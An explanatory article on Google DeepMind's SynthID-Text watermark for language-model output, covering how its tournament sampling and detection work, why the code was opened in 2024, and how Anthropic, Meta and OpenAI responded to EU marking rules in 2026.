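# Sumanth Dathathri and the Open Release of SynthID-Text

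## What was released in October 2024 and how it works

SynthID-Text is a method for watermarking text generated by large language models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, developed it in a project led by Sumanth Dathathri and Pushmeet Kohli, and made the code public on 23 October 2024 so that other developers could watermark their own models' output. A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers cannot see it, but software with the watermarking key, a set of secret numbers, can test for it. SynthID-Text creates the pattern while the model is writing and adds nothing to the finished text.

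Dathathri is the first of 24 authors listed on the *Nature* article that describes the method, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, and Kohli, a vice president of research at Google DeepMind, is the last. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) names the two as the project's leaders and lists six colleagues for key research and engineering work. It also credits two of those six, Po-Sen Huang and Johannes Welbl, with helping to start the project.

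That announcement dates from 14 May 2024. Google began using the watermark in its Gemini chatbot that month, but was still only planning to publish the code, "later this summer". The code came out in the autumn. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), dated 23 October, announced that the watermark would arrive later that day in version 4.46.0 of Transformers, the company's open-source library for running language models. The library's public change record shows that the developer who signs as gante (2024) merged the code that day, in *Add SynthID (watermerking by Google DeepMind)*, after work that went back at least to 19 August. For Google, Mullins (2024), in *Evolving the Responsible Generative AI Toolkit with new tools for every LLM*, told developers the same day that they could get the tool through Hugging Face and through Google's own toolkit.

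### Why a watermark needs a choice of words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it samples the next token, meaning that it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "This morning the sky was", and the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4. Either word would fit, and an ordinary program chooses between them with a random number. SynthID-Text chooses with numbers that look random but are computed from the key and the preceding words. Anyone with the key can compute those numbers again later and check whether the text tends to contain the words they made more likely to be chosen.

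A single word choice, such as "grey", doesn't prove that a text is watermarked, since a person might have written it too. The evidence builds up over hundreds of tokens, and only where the model had a real choice. Google DeepMind gives the question "What is the capital of France?" and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem as examples of prompts that suit the method poorly. In these cases the model puts nearly all its probability on one token, and a watermark strong enough to detect would make the answer wrong. Essays, theatre scripts and variations on an email suit the method much better.

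### Tournament sampling

To choose each token, SynthID-Text gives every candidate a score called a g-value. The software feeds a key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate into a hash function, which produces a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input. The g-value is 0 or 1, depending on whether that number is even or odd. The choice runs through several layers, each with its own key, so a candidate has a separate g-value in every layer (Desyatirikov, 2026, *Watermark Claims Under Test*).

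With three layers, the software draws eight candidate tokens from the model's probabilities. The same token can be drawn several times, and a likely one usually is. The software pairs the candidates and keeps the token in each pair with the higher first-layer g-value, choosing at random if the two are equal. It then pairs the four winners and compares their second-layer g-values, and compares the remaining two by their third-layer g-values. The final winner becomes the next token of the text. Because all the candidates come from the model's probabilities, a token that the model considers very unlikely is seldom among them.

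In general m layers need 2<sup>m</sup> candidates. Thirty layers would need more than a billion for every token, which nobody could run in practice. For contests between two candidates with scores of 0 and 1, however, a formula gives the winner's probabilities, and the software can sample from those directly. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (2025) calls this vectorized tournament sampling. One layer changes the probability p(w) of a token w to

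p′(w) = p(w) × (1 + g(w) − r),

where g(w) is the token's g-value and r is the sum of p(w)g(w) over all tokens, in other words the total probability of the tokens that score 1. The new probabilities then go into the same formula for the next layer. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) credits Dathathri and colleagues with the proof that this procedure matches a contest between two independently drawn tokens. The reasoning is short. A token that scores 1 beats every opponent that scores 0 and wins half its ties, which gives it p(w)(2 − r) over the two draws. A token that scores 0 can win only against other zeros, which leaves it p(w)(1 − r).

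For "overcast" and "grey" there are four possible cases:

| g-value of "overcast" | g-value of "grey" | r | New probability of "overcast" | New probability of "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.16 |

If both words get the same score, their probabilities don't change. If only "grey" scores 1, "overcast" wins only when both draws are "overcast", which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so the probability of "grey" rises from 0.4 to 0.64. If only "overcast" scores 1, "grey" wins only when both draws are "grey", so its probability falls to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

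The four cases are equally likely across all possible keys, so the average probability of "grey" is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.64 + 0.16) / 4 = 0.40, its original value. This is what "non-distortionary" means. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents another watermark based on the same formula, explains that this holds in general because g(w) and r both average one half, so the factor 1 + g(w) − r averages 1. Since the g-values of different layers are independent, this remains true after any number of layers.

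The result depends on each contest having two draws, the configuration that *Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (2026) describes as non-distortionary. If three draws competed at once, "grey" would win with probability 0.784 when it alone scored 1 and 0.064 when "overcast" alone did, and its average would rise to 0.412. The watermark would be stronger, but the model's word frequencies would shift. The journal's press summary on Nature Asia (2024) reports that SynthID-Text also has a "distortionary" mode that makes this kind of trade-off, improving the watermark at a slight loss of quality.

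Even the non-distortionary mode preserves the probabilities only on average over keys. An operator uses a particular set of keys, and with those keys "grey" has the same g-value every time it is a candidate after the same words. With a single layer and the third row of the table, someone who sent the same prompt a thousand times would get "grey" about 640 times instead of 400. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) state in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* that an unbiased watermark preserves the model's distribution when one averages over fresh randomness.

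Phrases that recur within a single text would cause a problem, because the watermark would apply the same preference each time. SynthID-Text therefore applies the watermark only the first time a given run of preceding tokens appears and samples normally when the run recurs, a rule known as repeated-context masking. Desyatirikov points out that the version in Transformers starts each response with an empty record of these runs and does not scan the prompt. When the model copies a phrase from the prompt, the software therefore treats it as new and marks the word that follows.

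### Detection

A detector needs the text, the keys and the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), but not the language model. It recomputes each token's g-values in every layer and, in the simplest version, averages them. Text from any other source has no relation to the keys, so about half its g-values are 1. The share is higher in marked text, and it increases with the model's uncertainty about the next token. In the choice between "overcast" and "grey", the chosen token's first-layer g-value is 1 in 62% of cases, averaged over keys. If the model were 99% sure of "Paris" and had one alternative, the figure would be 50.5%, hardly distinguishable from chance.

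For example, a 200-token passage scored with a 30-layer watermark has 6,000 g-values. If the passage is unmarked and the g-values are independent, their expected average is 0.5, with a standard error of √(0.25 / 6,000), or about 0.0065. An average of 0.52 is about three standard errors above that, which would happen by chance in roughly one unmarked passage in a thousand. In a 50-token passage, the same average would be only one and a half standard errors above 0.5, which is weak evidence of a watermark.

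Because of the independence assumption, the detector has to leave repeated phrases out of the count. They yield the same g-values again and would inflate the apparent amount of evidence. The threshold sets the false positive rate, the share of unmarked passages that a detector wrongly reports as marked. Google DeepMind's *SynthID Text* (2024), the project's page on the code-hosting site GitHub, advises users of the simpler detectors to work out thresholds for specific text lengths. In *Watermark for LLM-Generated Text* (2024), the security writer Bruce Schneier was impressed by how little text the method needs, which he put at 200 tokens. That number is hard to use because he gave no false positive rate.

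A plain average also gives every layer equal weight, although later layers tend to carry less evidence, because each layer tends to concentrate the probability on fewer tokens and leave less choice for the next. In the example, the share of 1s falls from 62% in the first layer to just under 61% in the second. Dathathri and colleagues therefore proposed a weighted mean that counts the early layers more, as *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains. The gain may be small. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* leaves the weighted version out of its comparison, partly because it performs almost the same as the plain average.

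The more powerful option is a Bayesian detector, a small machine-learning model that learns from examples how the g-values of marked and unmarked text differ and returns a probability that a passage carries the mark. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation*, the library's documentation, gives the detector's default prior as 0.5, which assumes that half of all texts are marked. With that prior, a score of 0.9 would overstate the chance that a passage is marked if marked text is rare in the collection being checked. John Thickstun, a Cornell computer scientist who works on text watermarks, told Axios in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) that the tools report probabilities rather than a yes or no, and that teachers and other users have to interpret them with some sophistication.

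A positive result means only that the passage matches a particular set of keys. SynthID-Text embeds no message, such as the time of writing or the name of the model, so Jiang, Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues (2026) class it as a "zero-bit" watermark in *MirrorMark*. They propose an extension that would add a message.

### The code

Google DeepMind and Hugging Face published two versions of the software. The version in Transformers is for real products. A developer writes a configuration, turns on sampling, and passes both settings to `model.generate()`, the library's ordinary command for producing text. The software then adjusts the token probabilities at each step without changing or retraining the model, so it works with any language model that runs in the library.

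The configuration requires a list of keys and a setting called `ngram_len`. Hugging Face recommends 20 to 30 randomly generated keys to balance detectability and text quality. The sample code in the library's documentation lists only nine, so a developer who copied it unchanged would get a weaker watermark with publicly known keys. `ngram_len` sets how many tokens are used to compute each g-value. The suggested value is 5 (the candidate token and the four before it), and the minimum is 2. A larger value makes the watermark easier to detect in unedited text but easier to damage by editing, because changing one word alters the g-values of every token whose window includes it.

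Detecting the watermark takes more work than applying it, because a developer has to train a Bayesian detector for each configuration, using text that the model produced with and without the watermark. Hugging Face recommends at least 10,000 examples. Models with the same tokenizer can share a configuration and a detector if the training examples include text from all of them. The library contains the code for marking text and running a trained detector, but the training code is in a separate research project. The supplied detector works only with the non-distortionary mode and g-values of 0 and 1.

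Google DeepMind also published reference code on GitHub so that researchers could reproduce the *Nature* results. It includes a notebook that runs on GPT-2 and Google's small Gemma models, along with all three detectors (mean, weighted mean and Bayesian). Google DeepMind states that this code is not for production use. The watermarking software has a single fixed configuration, and its hash function is not guaranteed to be cryptographically secure. The Apache 2.0 licence allows anyone to use and modify the code, including commercially.

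A company can use the published code to watermark its own model's text and detect it later, but outsiders cannot use it to check whether a passage came from Gemini, because Google did not release its own keys. Kohli told Axios that developers would "introduce their own private key". Hugging Face advises developers to give each model its own configuration and store it securely, since anyone who obtained it might be able to imitate the watermark.

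### Tests of text quality

In the largest test, the researchers compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses, some watermarked and some not. According to Axios, the team reported that users noticed no difference in quality or usefulness. Nature Asia's summary is a little more cautious, stating that the results "suggest" the non-distortionary mode did not lower quality.

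With that many responses, a drop in quality large enough to annoy ordinary users should have shown up in the ratings. That is good evidence for a chatbot operator but weaker evidence about accuracy, because people choose whether to rate an answer, did not see the marked and unmarked versions side by side, and may well approve of a wrong answer if they don't know the right one. An average over all conversations could also hide a drop in quality on some narrow kind of task. The result covers only Google's settings, not the keys and window length another developer might pick.

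A smaller study addressed one of these gaps by having people compare marked and unmarked answers side by side. The answers came from Gemma 7B, a Google model that anyone can download, and the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Computing's *Google open sources SynthID AI watermarking toolkit* quotes the authors' conclusion that these ratings, together with standard benchmarks, show no change in the model's capabilities. Google DeepMind released the ratings along with the code, so others can reanalyse them. But explanations for lay readers can be worded in many ways, so the ratings are weak evidence about computer code or legal drafting, where a near-synonym can be a mistake.

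Other researchers have reported drawbacks of watermarking that user ratings might miss. Desyatirikov cites one study that found lower performance on practical tasks, another that found weaker instruction-following, and a third that found changes in how well models followed their safety training, but does not link these effects to SynthID-Text specifically.

### Limits stated at release

Hugging Face wrote in October that the watermark survives cropping, changes to a few words and mild paraphrasing. Google DeepMind had said much the same in May. The watermark is less effective on factual answers, and a detector's confidence score can drop sharply when someone thoroughly rewrites or translates the text.

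All of this follows from how the g-values work. With a window of five tokens, replacing one token in the middle of a 200-token passage disturbs the evidence at five positions at most. Replacing every fifth token would disturb every window, even though four fifths of the tokens would still be the model's own. Translation replaces nearly every token. The press summary in Nature Asia is blunter than the release post and reports the authors' caution that people can get around text watermarks by editing or paraphrasing. The two accounts are compatible if "mild" means changing a word here and there.

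Kohli told Axios that the tool's accuracy was very high but "not 100% foolproof". Hugging Face wrote that it was built to make malicious use of AI text harder, not to stop motivated adversaries directly, and suggested combining it with other detection methods.

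## Why Google DeepMind made the method public

Google DeepMind promised to open-source the method on the day it announced the watermark in Gemini. In its May 2024 post, the company warned that people could cause harm with generative AI, by accident or on purpose, if nobody could identify the content it produced. It gave misinformation and phishing as examples. To help prevent widespread misuse, the company said it was "working on bringing this technology to the broader AI ecosystem". It planned to publish a detailed research paper and add the code to its Responsible Generative AI Toolkit, a collection of guidance and software for developers.

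The October statements describe the narrower benefit of helping developers recognise their own text. Duboust (2024), in *Google makes its watermarking tool for text generated by AI open-source*, reported that Pushmeet Kohli told MIT Technology Review that other developers could now check whether a text had come from their own models, "making it easier for more developers to build AI responsibly". Google's post on X the same day offered the tool free to developers and businesses to "help them identify their AI-generated content". Some press coverage left out this limit. Digital Trends' *Google's AI detection tool is now available for anyone to try* includes the post on X but describes SynthID as letting users verify whether humans or machines made a piece of content.

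The launch posts made this misreading easy. Dathathri co-wrote the Hugging Face post, which opens with the question of whether readers find it difficult to tell human writing from AI writing. The SynthID Text section of Mullins's post begins with much the same question. The Hugging Face post describes the ability to identify AI-generated content as essential to trust in information, but further down it gives the tool's primary goal as helping a developer determine "if text was generated from your LLM". The published code doesn't let a teacher check whether a suspicious essay was written by AI, because she has no keys for whatever model the student may have used.

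Mullins, a Google software engineer, presented the watermark as part of a wider change to the toolkit. The toolkit had previously served developers of open models, and Google was now adding features for "any LLMs, whether it's Gemma, Gemini, or any other model". The other additions were a library that helps developers refine their prompts and an easier way to run a prompt-debugging tool on Google's cloud service. Mullins also asked open-source programmers to help bring the watermark to more software frameworks. The acknowledgements reproduced in Scimex's *Can we 'watermark' AI-generated text so we know where it came from?* thank him for helping to open-source the work.

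### Dathathri's own statements

Dathathri's personal reasons are harder to establish. He does not seem to have given a published interview about the decision, and the evidence of his view comes mainly from the *Nature* article and the Hugging Face post, which he signed with colleagues.

Dathathri gave an online talk to developers in early 2025, advertised in BuzzRobot's *Watermarking AI-generated content with SynthID-Text by Google DeepMind*. The advertised topics were technical and included speculative sampling, which makes a commercial chatbot faster by having a small model draft several tokens that the large model then checks together. An operator whose watermark didn't work with this technique would lose that speed. The registration page, which introduces Dathathri as a research scientist at Google DeepMind and records 138 attendees, only briefly covers the purpose of watermarking. According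 to the page, watermarking can help limit "accidental or deliberate misuse", but strict requirements for quality, detectability and efficiency had kept it out of production systems. This is a reason to build an efficient watermark, but it doesn't explain why Google released the code.

In the abstract of a 2025 talk at the University of Edinburgh, Abigail See, one of the researchers Google DeepMind credited in May 2024, wrote that marking text could also improve the training of future AI models. Developers train models on Common Crawl, an archive of more than 100 billion web pages. Henry Thompson, an Edinburgh computer scientist who spoke at the same workshop, expects the proportion of information that is both new and true to fall as language models write more of the web. Developers that could recognise machine-written pages could leave them out of their training data. AI companies therefore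 have their own interest in seeing watermarks spread, although See's abstract does not connect this interest with the open release.

### The argument from coverage

Together, these statements form an argument that none of them contains in full. A detector finds only text watermarked with a key it holds, so a company that watermarks its own output can trace only that output. Tracing more AI text requires other developers to watermark theirs, and free, working code makes this easier for them. Making the code public also lets outsiders test the method before anyone relies on it.

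Testing for Google's watermark reveals only whether one of Google's bots made the content. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University who did not work on SynthID, described this starting problem in Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content*. "There will be other models that don't have watermarks," he said. "How do you recognize them?"

Suppose that AI wrote 50 essays in a pile of 100, and that the available detectors never make a mistake. If watermarked models wrote only 10 of the 50, then 90 essays carry no watermark, and AI wrote 40 of those. An essay without a watermark still has a 44% chance of being AI-written, compared with 50% before the test. If watermarked models wrote 45 of the 50, the chance falls to 5 in 55, or 9%. A teacher therefore learns little from a negative result until most of the models that students use watermark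 their text.

John Thickstun, the Cornell researcher, told Axios that wide coverage would also help regulators, who have no way of knowing what percentage of the content on Facebook or X is AI-generated. The question would become much easier, he said, if the top five providers of text and image generators watermarked their output. A detector doesn't have to be right about every post to be useful for this estimate. Suppose it flags 13% of posts, and tests show it catches 80% of watermarked posts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The share of watermarked posts is then about (0.13 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or 15%. For text, the estimate would work better on articles than on typical social media posts, which are too short to provide much evidence.

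Open code lets many companies use the same method, but Thickstun's proposal also requires them to agree on who may run the detectors, which the October statements leave out. If five companies each use their own secret keys, a regulator or teacher needs access to five detectors. Hugging Face's post suggests only that a developer upload its detector to a private repository for use within its own organisation. If each of the five detectors wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts, and their errors were independent, together they would flag about 4.9%. Each would therefore need a stricter threshold, and would then miss more marked text.

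Google comes closest to saying that free code lowers the cost of watermarking in Kohli's remark about "making it easier". The press release from Springer Nature, *Nature*'s publisher, says the watermark has a negligible effect on the computing power a model needs, "reducing the barrier to implementation". Kohli told Axios that even a very sophisticated method would be "no use" if it couldn't run at the scale at which people use AI. Developers do save money on code and computing, but they still have to train a detector and protect the keys. The savings probably matter most to small companies that have no watermarking researchers.

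João Gante, the Hugging Face engineer who merged the code into Transformers, saw a benefit in outside testing. He spoke to MIT Technology Review about "better accessibility and the ability to confirm its capabilities", the Columbia Journalism Review reported, and said that with these in place, "I want to believe that watermarking will become the standard". *Nature*'s editors, in an editorial excerpted in the University of Maryland's *AI watermarking must be watertight to be effective*, wrote that OpenAI was testing a version of the same approach, but that there was little literature on how the technology worked or on its strengths and weaknesses. They therefore called for more researchers to take it up.

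With the public code, outside researchers can now measure the rate of false alarms on their own models and on whatever kinds of writing concern them. Teddy Furon, a watermarking researcher at the French institute Inria, wrote in his abstract for the Edinburgh workshop that the scientific literature had underestimated how hard it is to evaluate the probability of false alarms. Outsiders can't repeat the test on 20 million Gemini responses, because it required Google's users.

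### Whether developers want to mark their text

The argument holds only if other developers would watermark their text once it was easy enough. The Columbia Journalism Review suggested a week after the release that it might serve as a "nudge" to other large AI companies, but added that watermarking tools would become useful only if companies agreed to use them.

As its main example, the magazine cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text and a tool to detect it about a year earlier, but had held them back because its staff disagreed about releasing them. In an OpenAI survey, nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the technology would put them off. OpenAI already had working code, so a free copy of Google's would not have removed the obstacle to release.

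OpenAI's survey points to an incentive problem. A company that watermarks its text risks losing users to competitors that don't, while much of the benefit goes to teachers, publishers and readers. If Gemini kept its users after Google began watermarking its text, that could ease the worry. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't show whether the worry is justified, because they measured satisfaction with the answers, while OpenAI's survey measured how people felt about a tool that could expose their use of AI.

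Developers with a legal duty to identify AI-generated content must do so whether or not their users like it, and a free tool saves them work. In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House to develop ways of telling users when content is AI-generated, such as watermarks. The Columbia Journalism Review also pointed to new rules in the European Union, California and China. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A tool capable of adding a watermark to AI-generated text* (2024), the computational linguist Pablo Haya Coll noted that watermarking fits the EU's AI Act, which requires some providers to make AI-generated content identifiable. Legal duty is probably the best answer to the OpenAI example, but Google's launch posts don't make that argument. They appeal to developers who want to build AI responsibly.

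### First reactions from researchers

Most of the outside experts journalists consulted welcomed the release but doubted it would be enough. Furong Huang, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, told Science News Explores she was "excited to see Google taking this step for the tech community". Yang called Google's use of SynthID across its bots "really significant", but "not a complete solution" to problems such as cheating and misinformation.

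Part of the enthusiasm came from the poor record of the alternatives. Tools such as GPTZero look for signs of machine writing, such as how varied the text is, so they need no help from the company that made the model. But they make mistakes, and Axios noted that some had led to students being falsely accused of cheating. Google DeepMind had also written in May that such classifiers often perform well only on particular tasks. Yang's team built a tool of this kind, Raidar, which can help detect AI text that has no watermark. Huang said that "watermarking enables much more reliable detection". However, watermarking requires the developer's cooperation, so the case for open release depends heavily on other developers joining in.

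Haya called the method technically robust but expected wide adoption to remain difficult, mainly because editing or paraphrasing a text makes the watermark harder to detect. This could worsen the problem that the OpenAI example suggests, since a company has less reason to risk annoying its users for a watermark that a paraphrasing tool can weaken.

*Nature*'s editors took a similar position. They called the work "an important milestone" but thought there was "still some way to go" before companies and regulators could confidently tell whether a person or a machine had written a text. In a passage quoted by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, they wrote that a determined individual could still remove a watermark fairly easily and that the technique was "in its infancy".

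Google had conceded much of this in its May post, where it said that the watermark "isn't a silver bullet" and was not built to directly stop motivated adversaries "like cyberattackers or hackers". Yang thought that even a law requiring watermarks would leave "truly malicious people" with ways around it, such as removing the watermarking code. Gante's hope that a common standard would help detect malicious use is therefore realistic mainly when the malicious users are careless. The case for open release is stronger for the accidental harms that Google mentioned in May, where nobody is trying to hide anything. For example, an editor might unknowingly accept a chatbot's article from a contributor, or a developer might collect machine-written pages as training data.

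## Who has used SynthID-Text since the release

For most of the first two years, no other large developer visibly followed Google in watermarking text. In July 2025, nine months after the release, the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, compared how seven companies marked their output. It found a text watermark in use only at Google DeepMind. OpenAI had a research watermark but had not released it, and the institute found none at Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI.

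Smaller developers may have used the code without anyone noticing, and there seem to be no public figures on how many have turned the watermark on. Download counts wouldn't reveal this, because the watermarking code comes with the Transformers library whether or not a developer uses it. Outsiders can't search published text for the watermark either, because they would need each developer's keys. The evidence therefore comes mostly from companies' own announcements, and the main ones came in 2026, when European law began to require marking.

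### The European marking rule

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificially generated. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The rule exempts systems to the extent that they only assist with standard editing.

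These duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, describes an amendment that gave providers whose systems were already on the EU market until 2 December. On the day this grace period ended, Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that a large company that fails to comply risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

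Article 50 doesn't prescribe SynthID-Text or any other method. A Code of Practice drafted by independent experts gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use its measures to show that they comply with the law. Others must show that their own methods are adequate, and national authorities will judge them case by case. The code excludes text passages of under 200 tokens, according to United Nations University's *Provenance, Not Proof*. This cut-off is sensible because short passages carry little evidence.

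About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266, of which 103 had signed the section for providers. That section is also open to companies that sell marking and detection tools, and its signatories include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona, so 103 signatures do not mean 103 new text watermarks. Of the seven companies in the Future of Life Institute's table, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed the providers' section. DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI are not on the list, although the legal duty still covers any system they offer in the EU.

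There seems to be no public count of the providers that had started marking text by 2 December, but the largest American developers have described their plans. Only one of them, Anthropic, has said that it uses Google's approach.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. *How Claude's text watermark works*, dated 14 August, describes the watermark as a version of the SynthID-Text approach and cites the *Nature* article. Anthropic says the watermark is meant to comply with the AI Act but applies worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region".

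Anthropic applies the watermark in the model itself, so it appears in text from the Claude apps, the API and the coding tool Claude Code. It also appears in text from Claude models that customers use through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. A business that builds a product on Claude therefore produces watermarked text without installing anything.

The current list in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* contains 19 models, among them several older ones:

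| Model family | Watermark supported | Watermark supported, but unreliable with non-default sampling settings |
|---|---|---|
| Fable | 5.2, 5.1, 5 | |
| Mythos | 5.2, 5.1, 5 | |
| Opus | 5.5, 5, 4.8, 4.7 | 4.6, 4.5, 3 |
| Sonnet | 5.5, 5 | 4.6, 4.5 |
| Haiku | 5.5 | 4.5 |

The exceptions concern three settings. Temperature controls how strongly the software favours the most probable tokens, while `top_p` and `top_k` restrict the choice to the most probable ones. If a developer changes any of these settings on one of the six models in the last column, the output may not reliably carry the watermark, so someone who wanted unmarked text might only need to change a setting.

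Detection is in private preview. Anthropic offers access to regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations, European civil society groups and some businesses that have to check their own output. It plans to widen access over time. A positive result shows only that Claude probably processed the text at some point. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that a person's own writing may therefore trigger the detector after Claude has proofread, formatted or translated it. Anthropic replies that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a light proofread may leave too little to detect. A translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word.

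Anthropic is the best example of another company following Google, but it is weak evidence that releasing the code made a difference. The company credits the published article and doesn't mention the software. A laboratory that trains its own models has engineers who could write the sampling step from the article's formula, and they would have to fit that step into their own systems even if they used Google's code. Anthropic also places the method in a family that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, so it would have had other published designs to choose from.

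Google's experience in production probably mattered more than the released code. Anthropic cites Google's comparison of Gemini ratings and its side-by-side study, along with Anthropic's own internal testing, to support the claim that watermarking doesn't harm quality. Google could have published its results without releasing any code, although the code lets outsiders check part of the claim.

### The dispute over writing quality

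Users reacted angrily. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe online discussions with thousands of participants and press reports of cancelled subscriptions. The press reports don't show how many people cancelled. A tool that supposedly removed the watermark received more than 10,000 stars on GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users had suggested such a reaction.

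The writer John Gruber argued against the watermark in *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (Daring Fireball, 2026). He argued that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and he wants a model to choose the most precise word every time. A watermark sometimes makes a worse word more likely for reasons unrelated to the reader, so he concluded that "by definition it must make text worse". He also objected that Anthropic would mark private conversations that nobody else will read.

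Anthropic answers that the model was already choosing at random between words such as "overcast" and "grey", and that the watermark changes only the source of the randomness. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows the digits could later work out that the moves came from pi.

Anthropic's argument is stronger on this point. Ordinary sampling already picks the less likely word some of the time, and a non-distortionary watermark does so equally often on average over keys. Gruber is right that the key may decide a particular choice in favour of "grey", but without a watermark an ordinary random number would have decided it. Getting what he asks for would mean turning off random sampling and always taking the most probable token, which would leave a watermark no random choices to influence. Even then,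 the most probable word isn't necessarily the best one.

Gruber's criticism of the evidence is stronger. The *Nature* article, as he quotes it, reports that thumbs-up rates for watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses differed by 0.01% and thumbs-down rates by 0.02%. Gruber replied that nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down because it names bananas where pineapple would have been better. He also considers Gemini's prose inferior to begin with, which could make a small loss of quality harder to notice.

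Nemecek and colleagues avoided the problem of inattentive users by applying the open-source SynthID-Text code to two open-weight models and measuring the effect themselves. They compared the watermark's effect with that of changing the seed, the number that starts the random sampling. This is the right baseline because a user who asks the same question twice gets a different draw anyway. On prose, the watermark had no larger effect than a new seed. On computer code, with the settings they used, one model lost three points of correctness and the other showed no measurable loss, while detection remained close to chance.

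These results concern the published method, and Anthropic's configuration could behave better or worse. The company says it doesn't apply the watermark where an exact output is required, which should protect most code. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't check such assurances. Matched answers from Claude with and without the watermark would settle the question, but Anthropic has not released any.

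They also mention a drawback that Gruber overlooked. With a fixed key, repeated answers to the same prompt become more alike, even if no single answer gets worse. A novelist who regenerates a paragraph twenty times looking for a fresh phrase might notice this, though someone who asks for one email would not.

Other commentators argued about what writing is, a question that no test of the watermark can settle. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* agreed with Gruber and accused AI companies of seeing words as interchangeable. A friend of Gruber's replied on the technology site Six Colors that the scheme could be a perversion of writing only if language models wrote, but they "are simply generating text".

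### Meta and OpenAI build their own

Meta and OpenAI also turned to text watermarks in 2026, but neither adopted SynthID-Text. Meta's researchers came first. In May, their paper *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presented a method with its own public code. The method builds on Aaronson's proposal, known as the Gumbel-max watermark. For every candidate token, the software computes a pseudorandom number R between 0 and 1 from the key and the preceding tokens. It then picks the token with the highest value of R<sup>1/p</sup>, where p is the token's probability. Suppose "overcast" (p = 0.6) gets R = 0.5 and "grey" (p = 0.4) gets R = 0.7. The two values are about 0.32 and 0.41, so the software picks "grey".

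Over many keys, each token is chosen exactly in proportion to its probability. With one key, however, the same prompt always produces the same answer. SynthID-Text avoids this by drawing the candidates for its tournament at random. TextSeal switches at random between two keys for each token, which restores some variety but weakens detection.

TextSeal's basic detection test needs no trained detector. Scores for unmarked text follow a known statistical distribution, so an operator can calculate the threshold for any chosen false positive rate. SynthID-Text's simpler mean detector also needs no training, but operators have to train its Bayesian detector for each configuration. TextSeal can also look for marked stretches inside a longer document, such as AI-written paragraphs in a human essay. In Meta's tests, this still worked when unmarked text made the document ten times as long.

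Meta's researchers tested quality in 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages and found no perceptible difference. They also found that a model trained on TextSeal's output carries a detectable trace of the watermark. This gives AI companies a commercial reason to watermark text, because they could find out whether a competitor had trained a model on their output without permission.

OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, on 5 October. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* presents it as a response to the AI Act and calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations. The rollout is much narrower than Anthropic's. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks. It was "not making text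 watermarking a global default at launch", but business customers in any country could turn it on for some models. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID image watermark to its pictures in May 2026. For text, it built its own alternative, textGrain, even though Google's code was free. OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison.

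The company published detection rates for textGrain at a target false positive rate of 1%. For writing about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. Rates for mathematics were "substantially lower", because the subject allows less choice of words. Detection dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words had changed, though this figure must also depend on the length of the passage.

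Such a steep fall is not so surprising, because textGrain, like SynthID-Text, computes its preferences from the key and the preceding tokens. If a quarter of the tokens were changed at random, only 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or about 24%, of five-token windows would remain intact.

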